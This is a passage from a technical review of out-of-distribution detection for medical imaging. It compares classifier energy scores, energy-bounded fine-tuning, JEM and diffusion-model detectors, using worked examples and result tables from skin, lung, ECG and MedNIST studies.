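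Developers often deliberately train a network to be insensitive to a shift. For example, they may randomly vary the brightness of the training images so that the network works on different scanners. Brightness then hardly affects the later features, so a detector that uses them will have difficulty detecting a scanner that makes every image too bright. Adding features from the early stages helps, because these respond more to edges and texture. Lotfi and colleagues got their best overall result with features from all five stages, but the last two stages alone worked best for new diagnoses and patient groups.

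When a change in brightness has no effect on a network and the diagnosis is still right, failing to detect the change may do no harm. Failing to detect a stroke scan is more worrying, because the glioma classifier can output only glioblastoma or lower-grade glioma. The flow was only slightly better than chance at separating stroke scans from normal ones. If a stroke scan has the same features as a glioma scan, the classifier will give both the same tumour grade, and the detector will give both the same score because it uses the same features.

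## Energy scores taken from classifiers, 2020 to 2026

A hospital that already runs a diagnostic classifier can get an energy score from it without training anything else. The score uses only the logits, the classifier's raw outputs for each class before it converts them to probabilities. This post-hoc method adds almost no computing time. In ordinary classifiers, energy does not follow the density of the images, although the method's developers claimed that it does, which would give a hospital the benefits of a generative model without the work of training one. The reason for this mismatch helps explain how the score can fail on medical data.

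### Energy and the Gibbs distribution

An energy function assigns a single number, E(x), to every possible state x of a system. In physics the state might be an arrangement of atoms, and here it is an image. The Gibbs distribution converts energies into probabilities:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z

States with lower energy are more probable. A state x with energy E(x) has weight exp(−E(x)/T), where T is the temperature. Dividing each weight by Z, the sum of the weights over all possible states, gives probabilities that add up to 1. Z is called the normalizing constant or partition function. Raising T makes differences in energy matter less. For two states with energies 1 and 3, the weights at T = 1 are e⁻¹ = 0.368 and e⁻³ = 0.050, so the probabilities are 88% and 12%. At T = 2, they are 73% and 27%.

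An energy-based model is a network that assigns each image x a single number, its energy E(x). Developers can use almost any architecture, since the network need not be reversible, as a normalizing flow must be. However, converting energies into probabilities requires the normalizing constant Z, which is a sum over every possible image. A 64 × 64 greyscale image with 256 brightness levels per pixel can take 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ forms, or about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴, which is too many terms to add up.

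### The energy score and softmax confidence

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, noticed that a classifier's output already has the form of a Gibbs distribution. A classifier with K classes computes logits f₁(x) to f_K(x) and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function:

p(y|x) = exp(f_y(x)/T) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

If every pair of an image and a label has an energy E(x, y), the Gibbs distribution over labels for a fixed image is

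p(y|x) = exp(−E(x, y)/T) / Σᵢ exp(−E(x, i)/T)

The two expressions match if E(x, y) = −f_y(x). Physicists define the free energy of a system as −T times the logarithm of its partition function. Applying that definition to the sum over labels gives the energy score:

E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

Liu and colleagues recommend T = 1 because higher temperatures made detection worse in their tests. An input with higher energy counts as more OOD, but some papers reverse the sign. For example, *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) defines the score as log Σ exp(fᵢ), so a higher value counts as more normal.

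The usual alternative, softmax confidence, is the probability of the most likely class. At T = 1 its logarithm is

log max p(y|x) = f_max(x) + E(x)

where f_max is the largest logit. Familiar images tend to have a high f_max and a low energy, so the two terms pull in opposite directions and partly cancel. Liu and colleagues give an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

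The table works through four invented images for a classifier with two classes, pneumonia and no pneumonia.

| Image | Logits | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary radiograph | (6, 1) | 99.3% | −6.01 |
| Unfamiliar image | (3, −2) | 99.3% | −3.01 |
| Image with an artefact | (9, 1) | 99.97% | −9.00 |
| Ambiguous radiograph | (5.3, 5.3) | 50% | −5.99 |

The first two images have the same confidence because each image's logits differ by 5. Their energies differ by 3, so a threshold of −4 would accept the ordinary radiograph and flag the unfamiliar image. Energy also handles the ambiguous radiograph well. A detector that used confidence would flag it, even though a borderline case of pneumonia is in-distribution.

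Both scores are wrong for the artefact. If a bright metal token activates the features that the classifier associates with pneumonia and raises the first logit to 9, the image has the lowest energy of the four and appears more normal than the ordinary radiograph.

Energy is close to the negative of the largest logit, f_max. With K classes, it always lies between −f_max − log K and −f_max, an interval only 0.69 wide for two classes. A detector based on energy therefore mainly measures how strongly the image activates the highest-scoring class.

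### The CIFAR-10 result of 2020 and a later reversal

Liu and colleagues tested the score on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using six collections of OOD images. FPR95 here is the share of OOD images accepted as normal. All values are percentages.

| OOD images | Softmax FPR95 | Energy FPR95 | Softmax AUROC | Energy AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 56.03 | 33.68 | 89.83 | 92.62 |
| Places365 | 59.48 | 40.14 | 88.20 | 89.89 |
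| Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 88.50 | 85.22 |
| SVHN | 48.49 | 35.59 | 91.89 | 90.96 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80 | 8.26 | 95.65 | 98.35 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15 | 27.58 | 91.37 | 94.24 |
| Average | 51.04 | 33.01 | 90.90 | 91.88 |

The energy score became popular because it cut average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. But average AUROC rose by only about one point, and it fell on Textures and SVHN. Energy was therefore much better at the FPR95 threshold but hardly better at ranking images overall. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, FPR95 fell from 80.41% to 73.60%, so nearly three-quarters of the OOD images still went undetected.

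Energy's advantage on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to another network. In *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) report results for a ResNet-18 on a partly different set of OOD collections. Average FPR95 was 48.24% for energy and 37.21% for softmax confidence, reversing the earlier order. They define FPR95 without specifying which class counts as positive, so the two studies may have used opposite conventions. AUROC does not depend on that choice, and by that measure the scores nearly tied, at 90.00% for energy and 89.83% for softmax confidence. The largest logit alone, which is close to the energy, gave a similar 89.90%.

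### Whether energy tracks the density of images

Liu and colleagues describe energy as "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". The argument starts by treating the logits as a model of images and labels together, p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x))/Z. Adding up over the labels and taking logarithms gives, at T = 1,

−log p(x) = E(x) + log Z

Z is unknown, but it is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If two images have energies of −6 and −3, their log densities under this model differ by 3 whatever Z is. A hospital can therefore set its threshold on E(x) directly.

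The weak point is the assumption that this model describes the images. *Defending Black-box Skeleton-based Human Activity Classifiers* (2022) splits the joint density into two factors, p(y|x) and p(x), and notes that classifier training maximises only the first. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, is the average of −log p(y|x) over the labelled training images, so it penalises wrong or low-confidence diagnoses but has no term for how common an image is.

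Adding the same number c(x) to all the logits of an image x changes its energy from E(x) to E(x) − c(x). The factor exp(c(x)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels, so every probability and the training loss stay the same. For example, the logits (3, −2) and (6, 1) give the same probabilities, but their energies differ by c = 3. Since c can be any function of the image, two classifiers could agree on every diagnosis, with the same confidence, and still rank all images in opposite orders by energy.

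Liu and colleagues' second argument is that training lowers the energy of in-distribution images overall. For each labelled image, a training step raises the correct logit in proportion to 1 − p(y|x) and lowers each of the others in proportion to its own probability. The argument is plausible, though limited. For example, starting from logits of (0, 0), a step of size 1 applied directly to the logits gives (0.5, −0.5) and lowers the energy from −0.69 to −0.81.

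But the increases and decreases add up to zero, so the energy falls only because the gap between the logits widens. A rare image with an obvious diagnosis can therefore have a lower energy than a common image with a difficult one, the reverse of how a density would rank them. If the two logits of a binary classifier always added up to zero, energy and confidence would rank all images identically, because both would depend only on the size of the gap. In a real network, the overall level of the logits also varies because images share weights. This variation can happen to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, as it did in the CIFAR-10 experiment, but the training objective does not make it follow density.

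Later studies fit the view that energy measures how strongly an image activates the classifier. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) attributes energy's contribution to "abnormal activation magnitude and logit evidence". It combines energy with a score based on the geometry of the features, and the combination had a higher AUROC than either score alone. *GOOD* (2025) still interprets high energy as low image likelihood, but its results on ImageNet-100 depend on the type of OOD image. Energy separated natural species and scenes better than feature distance did, but feature distance was clearly better on textures. Textures was also the collection on which energy did worst in 2020, with an AUROC of 85.22% compared with 97.33% for the Mahalanobis distance.

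Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to all detectors that use a classifier's features or logits. They trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. The energy score has the same weakness because it depends on logits, which the network computes from those features.

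Li and colleagues also object that logit-based scores don't separate uncertainty about the label from uncertainty about where the image came from. Their first objection applies to both confidence and energy, but this one applies more to confidence, as the ambiguous radiograph in the earlier table shows.

### Models that report several findings

The formula so far assumes exactly one class is correct, but many chest radiograph models predict several findings at once, each with its own logit. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists a variant that computes an energy for each label and aggregates them. It also lists variants that use the gradient of the energy or take energies at several depths of the network. In a common form of the multi-label score, each finding contributes −log(1 + exp(f)), where f is its logit.

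This form of the score can make a healthy radiograph look more OOD than a diseased one. Suppose a model looks for eight findings, and a healthy radiograph gets a logit of −4 for each. Its total energy is −0.15. If one finding is present with a logit of 3, the total is −3.18, and the lower energy makes that radiograph look less OOD. Photographs in a multi-label collection normally contain at least one of the labelled objects, but many patients have none of the listed diseases. A hospital would need to check the score separately on healthy patients before using it.

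### Energy-bounded fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues also proposed changing the classifier so that energy separates the two groups better. They continue training on labelled in-distribution images and, at the same time, on a collection of outlier images that need no labels. The total loss is the cross-entropy plus 0.1 times

L = average of max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + average of max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

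The first term penalises in-distribution images whose energy is above the margin m_in, and the second penalises outliers whose energy is below m_out. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss can change when all the logits of an image rise or fall by the same amount, so it constrains a part of the energy that ordinary training does not.

The margins in the main text of the paper appear to be swapped. The main text lists −3, −5 and −7 as candidates for m_in and −15 to −27 for m_out, but the appendix lists the chosen values as m_in = −23 for CIFAR-10 and m_out = −5. The method needs m_in to be lower than m_out, as in the appendix. Suppose an in-distribution image and an outlier both have an energy of −10. With the appendix values, their penalties are 13² = 169 and 5² = 25, and training pushes their energies apart. With m_in = −5 and m_out = −23, both penalties are zero, so the two images can keep the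 same energy.

The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of pictures from the web, after removal of those that also appear in CIFAR. Fine-tuning took ten passes through the data and about six minutes on one graphics processor. On CIFAR-10, it cut average FPR95 from 33.01% to 3.32%, compared with 8.53% for Outlier Exposure, an earlier method that trains the classifier to give uniform probabilities on outliers. Fine-tuning hardly changed classification error.

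The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, where average FPR95 fell from 73.60% to 47.55%. On the resized LSUN images, FPR95 was still 64.83%, compared with 21.23% for the Mahalanobis distance without fine-tuning. A varied set of outliers therefore did not prepare the network equally well for every kind of OOD image. The team fine-tuned each network only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

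Wu and colleagues point out that log Z is constant while the network's weights are fixed, but fine-tuning changes them and therefore Z. Lowering E(x) then no longer guarantees a higher p(x), because log Z may rise by more than E(x) falls. They tracked an approximation to Z, calculated from a benchmark's images, and found that it fluctuated considerably during fine-tuning.

Their alternative replaces outliers from outside the training set with altered copies of the training images. They rotate or blur an image, cut pieces out of it, add noise, rearrange its parts or reduce it to edges. The new loss is lower when E(x⁺) − E(x) is large, where x is an ordinary training image and x⁺ is an altered copy. For any fixed set of weights, Z cancels and this difference equals log p(x) − log p(x⁺).

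On CIFAR-10, this lowered average FPR95 from 48.24% to 15.33%. The older loss with margins did almost as well, reaching 15.61% on the same altered images. The difference was larger on CIFAR-100, where average AUROC was 88.03% with the new loss and 83.32% with the old one. But the CIFAR-100 network became worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images, which closely resemble its training data, and AUROC for them fell from 79.05% to 75.22%.

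Altered copies would suit hospitals that have no collection of irregular scans. However, a network trained to give slightly blurred or tilted copies a high energy would also flag radiographs with the same flaws, even when they are usable.

### Choosing outliers for medical images

Wu and colleagues warn that public photographs differ greatly from medical images and may therefore make poor outliers. *RODEO* (2025) tests how much the choice of outliers matters. Its detectors also learn from outliers, although they do not use an energy score. The table gives their AUROCs, in per cent, on test images without adversarial attacks.

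| Outliers used in training | Head CT | Brain MRI | Tumour detection | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 59.0 | 45.3 | 51.7 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet photographs | 61.8 | 69.3 | 71.8 | 62.7 |
| Training images mixed with ImageNet | 54.4 | 57.3 | 76.4 | 69.2 |
| Generated to suit the training collection | 87.3 | 76.3 | 89.0 | 79.6 |

The tailored outliers gave the best results in all four columns, by 7 to 26 points. Random noise was almost useless, probably because a network can recognise it without learning anything about anatomy. If energy-bounded training behaves the same way, the 3.32% from CIFAR-10 is little help in predicting what a hospital would get with web photographs.

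Real outliers may be a practical alternative. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) describes a detector for CT scans that learns from known outliers using a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. It performed strongly with as few as 20 outlier scans. Its developers argue that hospitals can predict many common faults, such as a scan of the wrong body region. The method helps less with faults that nobody expects. Li and colleagues add that training on outliers does not remove the basic mismatch, because the classifier still learns to be uncertain about selected images rather than to recognise its own training distribution.

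### JEM and other trained energy-based models

To make energy a real density model, developers have to train p(x) as well as p(y|x). Lowering the energy of the training images is not enough, because a network could do that by lowering the energy of every possible image. The gradient of the negative log-likelihood with respect to the weights θ has two parts:

∂(−log p(x))/∂θ = ∂E(x)/∂θ − average over x′ from the model of ∂E(x′)/∂θ

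The second part comes from log Z. Gradient descent lowers the energy of a training image x and raises the energy of images x′ drawn from the model's distribution. When the model's distribution matches that of the training data, the two parts cancel on average and training settles.

Drawing x′ is the hard step. The usual method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, starts from some image and repeatedly moves it towards lower energy while adding noise:

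x′ₖ₊₁ = x′ₖ − (α/2) ∂E(x′ₖ)/∂x′ + ε

Here α is the step size and ε is random noise with variance α. With small enough steps and a long enough run, the images follow the model's distribution. Every step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so developers cut the run short. The images may then come from the wrong regions, so training raises the energy in the wrong places and the energies can diverge.

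*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to classifiers a year before the energy score appeared. Its joint energy-based model, JEM, uses the same energy formula but is trained to maximize log p(y|x) + log p(x). The first term is trained with ordinary cross-entropy and the second with Langevin sampling, according to the reading notes *your classifier is secretly an ebm* (2020). Grathwohl and colleagues reported that JEM had better calibration and OOD detection than an ordinary classifier, and it could also generate images. Liu and colleagues object that JEM's training can be intractable and unstable.

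An older approach avoids the long sampling runs by training a second network to produce x′ directly. In *Deep Directed Generative Models with Energy-Based Probability Estimation* (2016), the energy function acts as a classifier that separates training examples from the second network's output, much like the discriminator of a GAN.

Liu and colleagues compared JEM with their own score. All the models in the table learned from CIFAR-10, and the values are AUROCs.

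| Model and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow with class labels | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| JEM, likelihood | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, softmax confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier, energy | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Classifier fine-tuned with outliers, energy | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

JEM was trained to fit the density of images, yet its likelihood did worse on all three collections than the energy of a classifier without such training. The energy score therefore probably works on these photographs because of the features the classifier learned from labels, not because it estimates density. The method in the last row had the advantage of using outlier images, which JEM did not use.

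Elflein (2021) came to a similar conclusion about trained energy-based models in general in his Munich master's thesis, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*. On images and tabular measurements, plain energy-based models did not consistently detect OOD data better than other density estimators. He had started from the idea that normalizing flows might fail because their layers have to be reversible. Energy-based models don't have this restriction, so removing it was not enough to make detection consistently better.

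### Skin images, lung sounds and movement, 2021

Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) tested the energy score on three kinds of health data in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*. They used a DenseNet-121 that sorts skin images into seven types of lesion, a ResNet-34 that recognises wheezes and crackles in lung recordings, and a small network that detects Parkinson's disease from a phone's motion sensor data. The skin model correctly classified 92.05% of images from its own collection and 74.00% from a related one, ISIC 2017. When the team gave it photographs of faces, it labelled them all as vascular lesions.

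They compared the energy score (T = 1, no fine-tuning) with the Mahalanobis distance and with Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features occur together. The last column gives the share of OOD inputs that energy detected (100% minus FPR95).

| Model | OOD data | Mahalanobis AUROC | Gram AUROC | Energy AUROC | Caught by energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | ISIC 2017 | 58.21 | 81.14 | 76.20 | 14.28 |
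| Skin | Faces | 99.98 | 98.20 | 80.45 | 0.00 |
| Skin | CIFAR-10 | 99.90 | 98.66 | 58.33 | 5.06 |
| Lung | Everyday sounds | 99.47 | 99.18 | 56.79 | 8.12 |
| Lung | Another stethoscope | 86.27 | 83.75 | 60.98 | 7.29 |
| Parkinson's | Activities, MotionSense | 99.86 | 99.94 | 58.71 | 0.00 |
| Parkinson's | Activities, MHEALTH | 100.00 | 99.99 | 41.41 | 0.00 |
| Parkinson's | Simulated symptoms | 99.89 | 99.96 | 95.91 | 70.00 |

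Energy had the lowest AUROC on every dataset except ISIC 2017. Its AUROC for faces was about 80%, but no face exceeded the threshold, because the 5% of skin images with the highest energies scored higher than every face. The detector would have accepted every face, and the model would have classified each one as a vascular lesion.

The Parkinson's model may be an unsuitable test of energy scores because it has only one output. With a single logit f, the formula reduces to E = −f. If Park and colleagues applied it unchanged, the score only measured how strongly the model predicted one of its two answers. In that case, the many everyday activities that the model mistook for Parkinsonian tremor would have had low energies and looked normal. A single output does not explain the poor results on skin images and lung sounds, whose models have seven and four classes. Energy scores have also done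 worse than chance on some later medical benchmarks.

Park and colleagues then converted the scores of the other two detectors into a confidence score from 0 to 100 and showed it to 192 people recruited online. Participants trusted results more when the score was high and less when it was low. The scores had a smaller effect on whether they would make a medical decision. The decisions had no real consequences, and the participants were members of the public rather than clinicians.

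### Heartbeats and capped activations, 2025

A study of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, had more mixed results. In *Trustworthy diagnosis of Electrocardiography signals based on out-of-distribution detection*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify some types of heartbeat and tested whether energy scores could detect the types left out of training. They kept each patient's heartbeats within a single training, validation or test set, so the network was never evaluated on patients from its training data.

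They combined energy with ReAct, which caps every activation in the layer before the logits at a limit c. The cap limits how far an artefact's large activations can lower the energy. Suppose the artefact's first logit of 9 is the sum of three activations of 3, and the second logit does not depend on them. A cap of 2 reduces the logits from (9, 1) to (6, 1) and raises the energy from −9.00 to −6.01. The image then looks as normal as an ordinary radiograph, rather than more normal.

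| Collection and unknown heartbeats | Softmax AUROC | Energy AUROC | Energy with ReAct, AUROC | Energy FPR95 | Energy with ReAct, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH, atrial premature and right bundle branch block | 70.39 | 95.98 | 97.27 | 5.71 | 5.71 |
| MIT-BIH, ventricular premature and left bundle branch block | 71.84 | 54.30 | 84.94 | 57.31 | 54.95 |
| INCART, atrial premature | 14.29 | 64.36 | 69.63 | 98.62 | 100 |

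The energy score alone did very well in the first test. But the MIT-BIH test set contains only ten recordings, and 1,254 of the 1,331 unknown heartbeats were of one type, right bundle branch block. Most of these may have come from very few patients, in which case the detector may have responded to features of those patients' recordings as much as to the condition.

In the second test, ReAct appears to raise AUROC by 30 points, but the AUROC reported for energy alone is doubtful. The paper also reports a detection error of 21.16% for energy alone, which by its formula requires an AUROC of at least 57.7%. FPR95 improved by only about two points, which suggests a much smaller benefit.

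On INCART, which contains data from other patients, the detector had an FPR95 of 100%, making it useless at that threshold. Yu and colleagues conclude that their method generalises well, citing an area under the precision-recall curve of 99.75%, but known heartbeats made up 99.39% of that test set, so a random ranking would score about 99.39%. They also chose the ReAct cap using a test set that contained unknown heartbeats, so even the better results are probably optimistic for a hospital that has no examples of the conditions it wants to detect.

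## Diffusion models as detectors, 2022 to 2026

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in small steps. From 2022, several groups used them to revive detection by reconstruction error. Developers have to set an autoencoder's bottleneck before training, but a diffusion model's bottleneck is the noise added to the test image, which they can change for each scan without retraining.

### Noising and denoising

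Training starts from a clean image x₀ and adds Gaussian noise over T steps, often 1,000. A schedule of small variances, β₁ to β_T, determines how much noise each step adds. If ᾱ_t is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t, the noised image is

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

where ε is standard normal noise, with one number for each pixel value. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, used a schedule in which β rises evenly from 0.0015 to 0.0195. At step 100, the image keeps 89% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.46. At step 500, those figures are 22% and 0.98. By step 1,000 almost nothing of the image is left.

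A network ε_θ receives x_t and t and learns to predict the noise, by minimising the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². Subtracting its prediction gives an estimate of the clean image:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

When x_t is very noisy, this estimate is blurry, because the best guess is an average of all the clean images that could have produced it. The program therefore removes a little noise, makes a new prediction and repeats. It produces a new image if it starts from pure noise, or a reconstruction of a scan if it starts from a partly noised version of that scan.

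Noise acts as a bottleneck. Suppose a pixel's values in normal images follow a standard normal distribution. The best estimate of the original value from the noisy value x_t is then √ᾱ_t x_t, which on average equals ᾱ_t times the original. An abnormal value of 4 is therefore reconstructed, on average, as about 3.1 from step 100, 1.6 from step 250 and 0.2 from step 500. The model preserves most of the abnormality at low noise but replaces it with a more typical value as noise increases. Heavy noise also destroys healthy detail, since a normal value of 1 is reconstructed as only 0.05 on average from step 500.

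Noise hides small features before large ones. Averaging over a block of 4 × 4 pixels cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter, so a network can still recognise a large organ in an image where a bright dot has vanished. No single noise level works well for detecting both small lesions and scans of the wrong body part.

### Reconstruction from 100 noise levels

Graham and colleagues avoided choosing one level by using many. Their detector, trained only on in-distribution images, processes each test image as follows:

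1. It adds noise at 100 evenly spaced levels, from step 10 to step 1,000.
2. It denoises each of the 100 copies.
3. It compares every reconstruction with the original in two ways. One is the mean squared error. The other is LPIPS, which passes both images through AlexNet, a network for recognising objects in photographs, and measures the distance between their features.
4. It converts each of the 200 measurements into a Z-score, by subtracting the average of that measurement on held-out normal images and dividing by its standard deviation.
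5. It averages the 200 Z-scores. A high average marks the image as OOD.

If an image's squared error at one noise level is 0.030, and normal images average 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.004, the Z-score is 2.5. Using Z-scores puts errors from different noise levels on the same scale. Otherwise, the heavily noised copies would dominate the average because their errors are large for every image.

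Denoising from step t takes t evaluations of the network, so the 100 reconstructions need 50,500 evaluations (10 + 20 + … + 1,000). A faster sampler, PLMS, takes ten steps at a time and cuts this to 5,050 (1 + 2 + … + 100). Using only 25 of the starting points cut the evaluations to 1,225 and lowered AUROC by 0.58 points on average. Using 13 cut them to 637 and lowered AUROC by 1.49 points. Graham and colleagues consider a delay of minutes acceptable in medical imaging but not in a self-driving car.

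They compared the method with eight others. Besides the likelihood scores, the table includes density-of-states estimation (DoSE), which flags unusual combinations of several statistics from a flow. The memory autoencoder can reconstruct scans only from a stored set of normal patterns. The single-level diffusion method is a modified AnoDDPM, an earlier lesion detector, and always denoises from step 250. Values are AUROCs in per cent, with the training collection named first.

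| Method | FashionMNIST, MNIST | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | CelebA, SVHN | SVHN, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 8.5 | 6.1 | 52.3 | 5.9 | 99.0 |
| Glow, five-model criterion (WAIC) | 8.8 | 6.0 | 52.5 | 5.7 | 99.0 |
| Glow, typicality | 81.1 | 88.6 | 40.3 | 88.8 | 97.1 |
| Glow, DoSE | 98.1 | 96.4 | 54.6 | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| Autoencoder | 75.0 | 3.2 | 75.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 |
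| Autoencoder with Mahalanobis distance | 94.9 | 4.5 | 71.8 | 9.6 | 99.3 |
| Memory autoencoder | 56.9 | 4.2 | 69.4 | 5.8 | 98.6 |
| Diffusion, one noise level | 91.8 | 37.8 | 60.2 | 67.3 | 90.4 |
| Diffusion, 100 noise levels | 97.4 | 97.9 | 68.5 | 100 | 99.0 |

Like the likelihood, the autoencoders failed when the out-of-distribution images were SVHN's house numbers. House numbers are smooth and simple, so an autoencoder trained on photographs reconstructs them with less error than it does photographs. The diffusion method did not fail this way, and it beat DoSE on 13 of the 15 pairs in the full study.

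Much of the improvement on house numbers came from LPIPS. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, squared error alone gave an AUROC of 37.8% with one noise level and 40.2% with all 100, both worse than chance. LPIPS alone gave 98.5%. LPIPS uses a network trained on photographs, which the likelihood methods did not have, so the gap between 97.9% and 6.1% does not measure the value of diffusion alone. Squared error was better on other pairs, such as SVHN against CelebA (99.7%, compared with 87.5% for LPIPS), and combining the two was the safest choice overall. The extra noise levels also helped without LPIPS, raising the AUROC for squared error on CelebA against SVHN from 67.3% to 77.5%.

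The study also tested images turned upside down, a plausible irregular input in a hospital. AUROC was 93.3% for faces and 88.6% for clothing, but only 63.2% for CIFAR-10 and 58.2% for house numbers. These were still the best results of any method compared.

### The MedNIST results

For a test on medical images, Graham and colleagues used MedNIST, which has six classes of 10,000 images each, all 64 × 64 pixels. They trained a separate detector on each class and treated the other five as OOD. The table gives AUROCs in per cent.

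| Method | Abdomen CT | Breast MRI | Chest CT | Chest X-ray | Hand X-ray | Head CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 92.9 | 98.7 | 97.1 | 54.9 | 73.6 | 96.0 |
| Glow, DoSE | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 76.5 | 88.9 | 99.9 |
| Autoencoder | 99.0 | 99.4 | 95.6 | 96.9 | 89.5 | 90.0 |
| Autoencoder with Mahalanobis distance | 99.6 | 99.7 | 95.3 | 99.0 | 95.6 | 93.6 |
| Diffusion, 100 noise levels | 99.7 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.7 |

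The diffusion detector never fell below 99.3%, and it did about as well on copies enlarged to 128 × 128 pixels. But a hand X-ray is easy to tell from a head CT because the two differ in outline, texture and how much of the frame is black. Even the plain autoencoder reached at least 89.5% on every class. MedNIST contains no shifts within a class, such as a change of scanner, an unknown disease, an implant or a badly exposed film. The results show that the detector reliably catches a scan sent to the wrong model, which is useful, but it has not been tested on these harder shifts.

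### Three-dimensional scans and pathology slides

A CT or MRI volume is far larger than a MedNIST image. A scan with 160 voxels along each side has about 4.1 million values, and denoising all of them thousands of times is impractical. In 2023, Graham's group used latent diffusion instead, in which an autoencoder compresses the scan before the diffusion model processes it. Compressing each side by a factor of four would leave 64,000 positions. However, the autoencoder's own mistakes add to the reconstruction error, and any fault that the compression removes never reaches the diffusion model.

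In 2024, Linmans and colleagues applied diffusion reconstruction to digital pathology, using slides from the Camelyon16 lymph-node collection. Raya's likelihood scores had earlier ranked tumour as more normal than healthy tissue on the same collection.

### Likelihood ratios from a diffusion model

A diffusion model also gives a bound on the likelihood, because its training loss is a simplified form of the ELBO. In *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Goodier and Campbell found that image complexity distorts this bound mostly at low noise levels. Faint noise is easy to see in a simple image, and therefore easy to predict, whether or not the image resembles the training data.

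Their score uses the low-noise part of the loss as its own background model. Let L(k) be the average error in predicting the noise over steps 0 to k, with somewhat more weight on later steps. The score is

L(k) − L(T)

and a low value counts as OOD. An image whose noise is easy to predict at low levels, but comparatively hard to predict overall, therefore gets flagged. This works like the ratio of Ren and colleagues but needs only one network. With k at half of T, the AUROC was 0.964 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.985 for FashionMNIST against MNIST. Lower values of k raised the second figure to 1.000 and never took the first below 0.947, so the choice of k mattered little.

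Goodier and Campbell report that the uncorrected bound also did well, with AUROCs of 0.941 and 0.784. Those figures are probably inverted, because their plot shows a higher loss for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN at every noise level, which should put the AUROC below 0.5. Subtracting each figure from 1 gives 0.059 and 0.216, close to the 0.064 and 0.240 that Kamkari and colleagues measured for diffusion likelihoods on the same pairs. If the reported figures are inverted, the correction helped much more than the paper claims. But both tests used foreign images simpler than the training images, and the score might do worse with the collections swapped, since complex foreign images have a high loss at low noise, which raises the score. The study included no medical images.

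### Diffusion trajectories, 2025

Abdi and colleagues dropped reconstruction in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*. Instead of adding random noise, their detector uses a differential equation to carry each image to noise along a fixed path. The network's predicted noise gives the direction at every point. The detector takes only five steps along this path, adding up the predictions and, separately, how fast they change from step to step. The second total reflects how sharply the path bends. The image's score is the sum of the sizes of the two totals, and the detector flags scores that are rare among normal validation images, whether high or low.

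The team tested six medical collections at 128 × 128 pixels. Near-OOD images came from held-out classes of the same collection, such as pneumonia when healthy images counted as normal. Far-OOD images came from the other collections. The table compares the method's AUROCs, in per cent, with those of a diffusion model that reconstructs images as if they were healthy, using squared error and LPIPS together to score the reconstructions.

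| Collection | Trajectory, near | Reconstruction, near | Trajectory, far | Reconstruction, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 89.6 | 84.2 | 95.6 | 86.0 |
| Skin lesions | 77.3 | 74.8 | 99.1 | 66.0 |
| Colon pathology | 92.1 | 83.4 | 96.6 | 91.4 |
| Kidney tissue | 64.6 | 62.4 | 99.9 | 80.0 |
| Pneumonia X-rays | 86.8 | 82.6 | 100 | 72.8 |
| Covid-19 X-rays | 89.3 | 67.2 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

The trajectory method did better than reconstruction in all twelve comparisons and was faster, taking 55 milliseconds per image compared with 940. It was practically tied with its best rival, an energy-based model trained with synthetic outliers, on the four of six collections for which that model has results. The trajectory method averaged 80.9% near and 97.8% far on those four, compared with 79.8% and 97.9% for the energy-based model.

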